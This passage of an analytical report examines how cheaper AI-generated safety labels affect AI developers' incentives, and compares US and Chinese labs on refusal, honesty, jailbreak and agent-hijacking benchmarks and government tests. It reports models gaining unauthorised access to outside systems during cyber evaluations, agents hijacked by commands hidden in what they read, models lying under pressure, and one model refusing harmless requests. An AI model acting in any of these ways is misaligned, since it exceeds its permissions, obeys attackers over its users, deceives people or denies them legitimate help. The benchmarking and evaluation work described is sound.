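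OpenAI hasn't published the cost of the September pause, but its research computing cost nearly $14 million a day in 2024. If the pause left a tenth of that capacity idle for 11 days, it cost about $15 million, slightly more than ten million human comparisons would cost. The real figure could be much higher, because OpenAI's spending has grown since 2024, or lower if the company found other uses for the chips.

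OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. It has introduced safety cases (evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough), and it reviews each model before staff can use it and again before release. Cheaper labels could shorten the training before a review, but the review would still take time.

Anthropic has also had containment problems. Mills reports that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks, which suggests the test setup was at least partly to blame. *Anthropic S-1*, an analysis written by ChatGPT and published by Hetzscholdt (2026), adds that Anthropic delayed training a frontier model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. If that is correct, cheaper labels couldn't have shortened this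 costly delay either.

### Why time matters more than the price of labels

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $7.7 billion in revenue during the six weeks that Lambert's typical $500,000 vendor contract takes. If waiting for the labels delayed a release and lost the company 1 per cent of that revenue, the delay would cost $77 million, more than 150 times the price of the contract. The 1 per cent is an assumption, but even a loss of 0.01 per cent, or $770,000, would be more than the labels cost.

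For a large developer, AI labels therefore probably change incentives more by saving time than by saving money. A team that discovers a flaw shortly before a release could have an AI judge label new data within days, which makes fixing the flaw more attractive than releasing the model anyway. But the developer could also plan for the faster labelling from the start and release the model six weeks earlier, in which case it would be no safer than before.

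Testing is harder to speed up than labeling. After the team relabels its data, it has to retrain the model and repeat the evaluations, which may reveal further errors in the data. People also have to examine surprising results. Anthropic warns that its models could soon do more autonomous work than human reviewers can monitor. An AI reviewer could help, but someone would have to test it too.

The people who do this work are expensive. Anthropic's stock-based pay came to $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026 for about 5,300 employees, or roughly $415,000 each for the six months. At that rate, the $12.9 million saved on ten million comparisons would cover one year of stock-based pay for about 15 employees, not counting their salaries.

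AI progress is also leaving less time for safety work. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety rules, includes a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. Rijo reports that on 2 November 2026 the company told investors it might reach this threshold imminently. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had reached it, based on its expectations for future models. Reaching the threshold brings extra safety requirements. If new models arrive faster and each evaluation takes as long as before, a developer has to hire more evaluators, test less or wait, even with cheap labels.

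### What three state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that give large developers new reasons to work on safety. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires published safety frameworks, protections for whistleblowers, and reports of safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

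None of the laws requires a set amount of safety training, either as a number of examples or as a share of the budget. Labs could easily meet a quota of examples with cheap labels that taught the model nothing new. A fixed share of the budget would also be a poor target, judging by Olmo 3's safety scores.

A duty to report incidents makes accidents more expensive, because customers and courts are more likely to hear about them. In the single-lab formula, with β at 0.5, doubling the cost of accidents leads the lab to buy 59 per cent more safety labels at any given price, and so to spend 59 per cent more on them. But a developer that must report every incident it finds also has a reason not to look very hard. Audits could counter this if the auditors can examine how the developer searches for incidents.

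Each developer writes its own safety framework, so it can promise little more than it already does. But once the framework is published, the developer can't quietly drop a promise when a rival is about to release a stronger model. A framework that commits a developer to certain tests before release also protects the safety work that developers are most likely to cut under competition.

The fines are too small to matter much by themselves. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which Anthropic earns in about eight minutes. Bad publicity and lost contracts are probably stronger deterrents. MiniMax and Z.ai would have been exempt from the New York law based on their 2025 revenue ($53 million in nine months for MiniMax and $27 million in six for Z.ai), even though label prices matter more to them than to the largest developers.

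### Customers, liability and rivals

Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion each on average. Fried notes that many customers pay by usage, without multi-year commitments. A large customer that lost trust in Claude after a serious accident could therefore leave quickly, which gives Anthropic a much stronger reason to prevent such accidents than any saving on labels does.

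Customers can leave just as quickly for a more capable or cheaper model, and third-quarter results offer some evidence that this pressure is strong. Anthropic's revenue growth fell to 47 per cent, from 144 per cent in the previous quarter. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown largely to a period of weaker model quality compared with rivals, though seasonal demand may have contributed. Lower prices and contractual discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. There is no comparable evidence of how much revenue Anthropic gained by being safer.

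A safety commitment can also drive away customers. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A federal court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. The refusal might lead other customers to trust Anthropic more, but the company had to accept losing government business first.

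Liability gives developers a reason to prevent accidents they would have to pay for. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, so it could pay for a very large accident and has a lot to lose from one. It warns investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Damage beyond what the company and its insurers could pay for would add little to this incentive.

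Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and its purpose of developing AI responsibly. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) keeps this wording. The duty gives directors some room to resist commercial pressure by permitting safety spending that lowers profits, but it sets no minimum for that spending.

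Anthropic's founders will control 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote, so new investors can't outvote them to cut the safety budget. An independent trust can appoint a majority of the board, but Mowshowitz sees its role as good governance rather than AI safety. Anthropic's safety spending when a rival pulls ahead will therefore depend heavily on the founders' judgment.

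## Whether cheap data narrows or widens safety gaps between developers

Between November 2025 and May 2026, the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai almost caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI at refusing plainly harmful requests, but they remained as far behind as before at resisting attacks on AI agents. Cheap preference data is a plausible reason for the progress on refusals, which are easy to label and copy. It helps much less with resisting attacks, because that depends on finding attacks that aren't yet in any dataset.

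### What a price cut does to the gap

In the single-lab formula, with β at 0.5, a hundredfold price cut leads a cost-minimising lab to buy about 22 times as many labels, and its accidents per use fall by 78 per cent. Suppose a leading lab starts with 100 accidents per million uses and a follower with 1,000:

| Who buys more labels | Leader's accidents | Follower's accidents | Difference | Ratio |
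|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (start) | 100 | 1,000 | 900 | 10 |
| Both | 22 | 215 | 194 | 10 |
| Only the leader | 22 | 1,000 | 978 | 46 |
| Only the follower | 100 | 215 | 115 | 2 |

If both labs respond, the difference shrinks by more than three-quarters, but the follower's product is still ten times as accident-prone. Whether the gap has narrowed then depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. For simple refusals, the last row is probably the most realistic, since the largest developers could already afford all the human labels they wanted. But that row assumes the follower wants to be safer.

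### Cheap ways to catch up

A developer without a safety team can download the public prompt collections that Ai2 reused for Olmo 3. An AI judge could label 100,000 pairs of answers for about $1,000, compared with $130,000 for human labelers. That saving matters little to OpenAI, but without it a university group might do no safety training. But public collections contain only the harmful requests that people had thought of when they compiled them. Attackers can also read the collections and look for what they leave out.

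The judge can also be free. OpenAI has released the gpt-oss-safeguard family, open-weight models that support user-written safety policies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a twice-yearly report card on AI companies. But if many small developers rely on the same judge, they will share its blind spots. Their safety scores would then converge, and a single new kind of attack might work on all their models.

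It takes even less work to copy a stronger model's refusals, as Ai2 did when it trained Olmo 3 on answers from DeepSeek-R1. Some developers may have used this method, known as distillation, without permission. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* mentions Anthropic's allegation that Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek distilled Claude on a large scale, and similar concerns from OpenAI.

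Distillation can only pass on what the stronger model shows its users. Leading developers block some requests with separate filters that run alongside the model, and a copy trained on the model's answers doesn't include those filters. The copy doesn't learn the blocked skills either, which The Decoder suggests may explain why Kimi K3 was weak at hacking. A developer that distills Claude to make its own model better at programming also has a reason to discard Claude's refusals, since they teach no programming. Distillation therefore narrows the safety gap only if the developer keeps the refusals.

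Cheap data has not yet brought every serious developer up to a decent standard on basic refusals, which suggests that money isn't the main obstacle. In May 2026, Mistral's flagship model refused only 40 per cent of the requests in AIR-Bench, a Stanford-hosted academic test of 5,694 prompts that violate regulations or company policies. Mistral, Europe's best-known AI developer, could certainly have afforded $1,000 of labels, so either it didn't want a model that refused more or it thought the effort was better spent elsewhere.

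### Advantages that are harder to buy

Leading labs can use their strongest models as judges before anyone else has access to them. This gives them little advantage in judging responses to a request to hack a neighbour's wifi, because a mid-sized open model can identify a good refusal. The advantage is larger when the judge has to detect, from a record of 300 steps, that an agent hid a mistake. Other labs will probably have a judge of similar quality some months later, but by then the leading labs' agents may do longer tasks that are harder to check.

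Staff who can write and test safety policies are another advantage. A follower can easily borrow some of the written work, because Anthropic and OpenAI publish descriptions of how their models should behave, which can be given to an AI judge. But each developer has to test its own model. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and outside checks. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all got an F. Some of that difference may be due to secrecy, since the reviewers rely mainly on public information and can't tell whether a developer skipped a test or just didn't publish it.

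A company that hosts its model also learns from how people misuse it. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to try to break into roughly thirty organisations, and attributed the campaign to Chinese state-sponsored hackers. Anthropic can turn a case like this into training examples and tests. The developer of an open-weight model can't see what people do with copies on their own computers. But open-weight developers such as DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba also run chatbots, and by default they train on what users type, as most American developers do. This gives them some deployment data, though it may be more limited than Anthropic's.

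Filters may do more to widen the safety gap between developers. Developers can train filters on cheap synthetic examples, so falling data prices improve both filters and models. But only a company that hosts its model can ensure every request goes through the filter, so the same price cut is worth more to a developer that keeps its weights private.

Private expert data could also favour the leading labs, though it may not stay exclusive to them. Chinese labs already buy from some of the same US vendors, and data can be stolen. In March 2026, the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken four terabytes of data from Mercor. The asking price was reportedly $1 million, less than the $1.5 million Mercor was then paying its contractors each day. Kannegieter stresses that outsiders did not know how much of the four terabytes was training data, and there is no sign that any of it concerned safety.

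The last argument for widening is that followers are under more pressure to spend their savings on capability, as some of the racing models predict. Moonshot's record is mixed. It made Kimi K3.1 Pro much more capable but also removed cyberattack material from the training data. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It also reports that China had proposed export controls on AI-driven malware technology the week before, so Moonshot may also have had legal reasons.

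Leading developers also face competitive pressure. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approach dangerous thresholds, in some cases citing what competitors do. If leaders cut back on safety and followers don't improve, the safety gap narrows but everyone is worse off.

### What repeated tests found

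The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), its *AI Safety Index* (2025) from that December, and the July 2026 edition all include AIR-Bench results, so readers can compare results on the same test over a year. The two later editions also include an agent red-teaming test run by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. It measures how easily attackers can get an agent to leak secrets or break its instructions, often by hiding commands in material the agent reads.

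| Developer | AIR-Bench refusals, May 2025 | November 2025 | May 2026 | Agent vulnerability, November 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 90% | 86% | 40.0 | 44.5 |
| OpenAI | 85% | 93% | 93% | 54.0 | 41.5 |
| Google DeepMind | 74% | 74% | 77% | 90.6 | 68.0 |
| Meta | 69% | 71% | — | 86.6 | — |
| xAI | 51% | 40% | 77% | 65.0 | 90.1 |
| DeepSeek | 53% | 48% | 78% | 90.1 | 90.9 |
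| Z.ai | — | 55% | 94% | 83.4 | 75.8 |
| Alibaba | — | 79% | 86% | 87.2 | — |
| Mistral | — | — | 40% | — | 90.9 |

Higher scores are better for refusals, and lower scores are better for agent vulnerability. The models in May 2026 included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.1. Some companies are closed developers whatever their nationality. Alibaba, for instance, publishes the weights of many Qwen models but not of its flagship.

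DeepSeek trailed the average of Anthropic and OpenAI on AIR-Bench by about 31 points in May 2025, 44 in November and 12 a year after the first test. The gap first widened because the American companies had released new models while the institute was still reporting results for DeepSeek's R1. It narrowed when DeepSeek released V4. The size of a measured safety gap therefore depends heavily on which developers have just released models.

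The scores also contain some errors. R1's average fell by five points between the first two tests although its scores in the four main categories barely moved, so the averaging method probably changed. Google's 77 per cent in 2026 is lower than all four of its category scores, so it cannot be their average. These problems are small compared with Z.ai's 39-point rise, but part of that rise is due to the November test using GLM-4.5-Air, a smaller model than Z.ai's flagship at the time.

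The next table compares the average for Anthropic and OpenAI with the average for DeepSeek and Z.ai on tests of different kinds of safety. A positive number means the American pair did better.

| Test | What it measures | Gap in November 2025 (points) | Gap in May 2026 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | 40 | 4 |
| HarmBench (DeepSeek only) | Refusing despite jailbreaks | 48 | 29 |
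| MASK | Not lying under pressure | 30 | 11 |
| Machiavelli | Not deceiving others in long text games | −14 | 2 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Refusing hazardous expert questions | 38 | 36 |
| Agent red teaming | Resisting attacks on agents | 40 | 40 |

Developers converged most on basic refusals, as one would expect if these are cheap to copy. But basic refusals can be a poor guide to how well a model resists misuse. Mistral's model scored 0.91 on SimpleSafetyTests, which consists of plainly harmful requests, but only 0.47 on HarmBench. xAI improved its AIR-Bench score from 40 to 77 per cent while its agents became much easier to attack.

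A high refusal score can also mean that a model refuses too much. In May 2026, GLM-5.1 had the best AIR-Bench score of any model and by far the worst XSTest score, 0.46. XSTest measures whether a model helps with harmless requests as well as whether it refuses harmful ones. Caution may not fully explain the low score, because GLM-5.1 also did worst on SimpleSafetyTests. But a developer that trains a model on copied refusals without enough harmless examples could easily get similar scores.

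The gap on MASK narrowed mostly because Z.ai's score for lying fell from 42.7 to 15.8. Anthropic's rose from 3.9 to 17.1, though this compares a Sonnet model with an Opus model. There is little evidence about honesty in long tasks. In Machiavelli, which uses 30 text-based games, the American models started out more deceptive than the Chinese ones. But a model's behaviour in a game may be a poor guide to whether it would admit to skipping a test during a day of programming.

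Another academic test, TrustLLM, which 45 research institutions developed, showed almost no gap between companies. All eight scored between 60 and 64 per cent in November 2025. In May 2026, seven of the eight companies tested scored between 57 and 62 per cent, and Mistral scored 50. TrustLLM combines safety with truthfulness, fairness, privacy and other qualities, so the average can obscure weaknesses in one area.

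The Future of Life Institute's overall scores, which a panel of experts assigns on a scale where 4.0 is an A, changed less than the refusal test results. In July 2025, the scores averaged 2.17 for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and 0.82 for Meta, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek. A year later, the averages were 2.32 and 0.83, so the gap had widened slightly. Without xAI, whose score almost halved, it would have narrowed slightly. The scores also cover matters such as whistleblower protection, which preference data cannot improve.

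### Tests by government institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, examined one follower's model more closely in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026). CAISI gave the model 30 malicious hacking requests, first directly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them both ways, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

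CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks, each allowing up to 300 turns to build a working exploit for a flaw in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. The model never refused. It had apparently learned to recognise requests that sound malicious, but not dangerous tasks described in ordinary technical terms. On sensitive biology questions, it complied less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones.

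The results for agent hijacking follow a similar pattern. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to develop new attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than other open-weight models but less time than the closed American ones. Any developer can train against published attacks at little cost, but training against new ones requires a team, or at least a good automated attacker, to keep finding them. Z.ai published no results of its own for safeguards or agent security, so buyers had to rely on CAISI for both.

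These comparisons favour the American models in one respect. CAISI tested the American models with their filters on, as the public would use them, and the open-weight models without any added filters, as people would run them on their own machines. This compares the products fairly, but it can't show which developer trained its model better. CAISI is also part of a government that wants American AI to win. NIST, its parent agency, released an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek with a statement from the commerce secretary that "American AI dominates". The individual test results deserve more trust than the publicity around them.

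The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports similar findings about Moonshot's model. Kimi K3 was worse at hacking than American models, but its safeguards didn't stop it from carrying out offensive cyber tasks. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safety training, so all these results describe such models only as released.

### A lag of months in capability, but not in safety

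Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January, slightly more than in October 2025. CAISI's estimates are longer. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 about as capable as a model OpenAI had released six months earlier. Epoch AI tracks the best open model at any time, while CAISI assessed particular models, and the two use different tests.

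Measured in months, the safety gap is much less uniform. GLM-5.1 matched GPT-5.5 on basic refusals, so it had no lag there. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused less often than the Claude model the institute had tested a year earlier. On agent attacks, GLM-5.1 was more vulnerable than GPT-5 had been when OpenAI released it in August 2025, a lag of at least eight months. GLM-5.1 answered 98 per cent of the hazardous virology questions, and there is no reason to expect that figure to fall with time. Every developer wants a more capable model, so those behind in capability tend to reach the level the leaders had earlier. They won't necessarily do the same in safety, because some may not be trying to.

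A developer's models can also become more dangerous even if its lag behind the frontier and its level of safety stay constant. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on offensive hacking tasks, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) then found that Moonshot's model matched a closed model from June on three simulated networks, even though Moonshot had removed cyberattack data. This is consistent with Moonshot's aim of not extending the frontier. But the frontier advances whenever a closed lab releases a stronger model, so a follower can meet that aim and still release a far more dangerous model than it did a year earlier.

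### Why these patterns don't reveal the effect of prices

All developers can get AI labels at roughly the same price, so the price alone can't explain why Z.ai's model refused 94 per cent of requests and Mistral's refused 40 per cent. The companies also differ in their customers, the laws they work under, their views on how much a model should refuse, and the age of the models tested. A correlation between more synthetic data and safer models would appear even if the data contributed nothing, because rich developers can afford both more synthetic data and more testers.

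Comparing the same developers over time removes some of these differences but adds others. Between November 2025 and May 2026, the underlying models improved and California's safety law took effect. Companies had also seen their low scores published. Because AIR-Bench is public, a developer could train on similar prompts, or on the test itself, and raise its score without making its models much safer in general.

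Comparing types of safety that cheap data should affect differently is more informative. If label prices mattered, followers should have improved most where labels are easy to produce. The gap narrowed on AIR-Bench but not on agent attacks, which fits this prediction. Virology fits less well. Judging a difficult virology question may take an expert, but a developer could cheaply train its model to refuse nearly all of them, though this would frustrate some biologists. Google could easily afford both labels and experts, and its model still answered 99.5 per cent of the questions. For at least this kind of safety, developers seem to differ mainly in what they have decided to allow.

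A price change that affected only some developers would be better evidence. For example, a leading lab might suddenly stop companies in one country from using its model as a judge. If those companies' next models became worse at refusing harmful requests than similar models from elsewhere, but resisted new attacks as well as before, the price of judging would be a likely cause.
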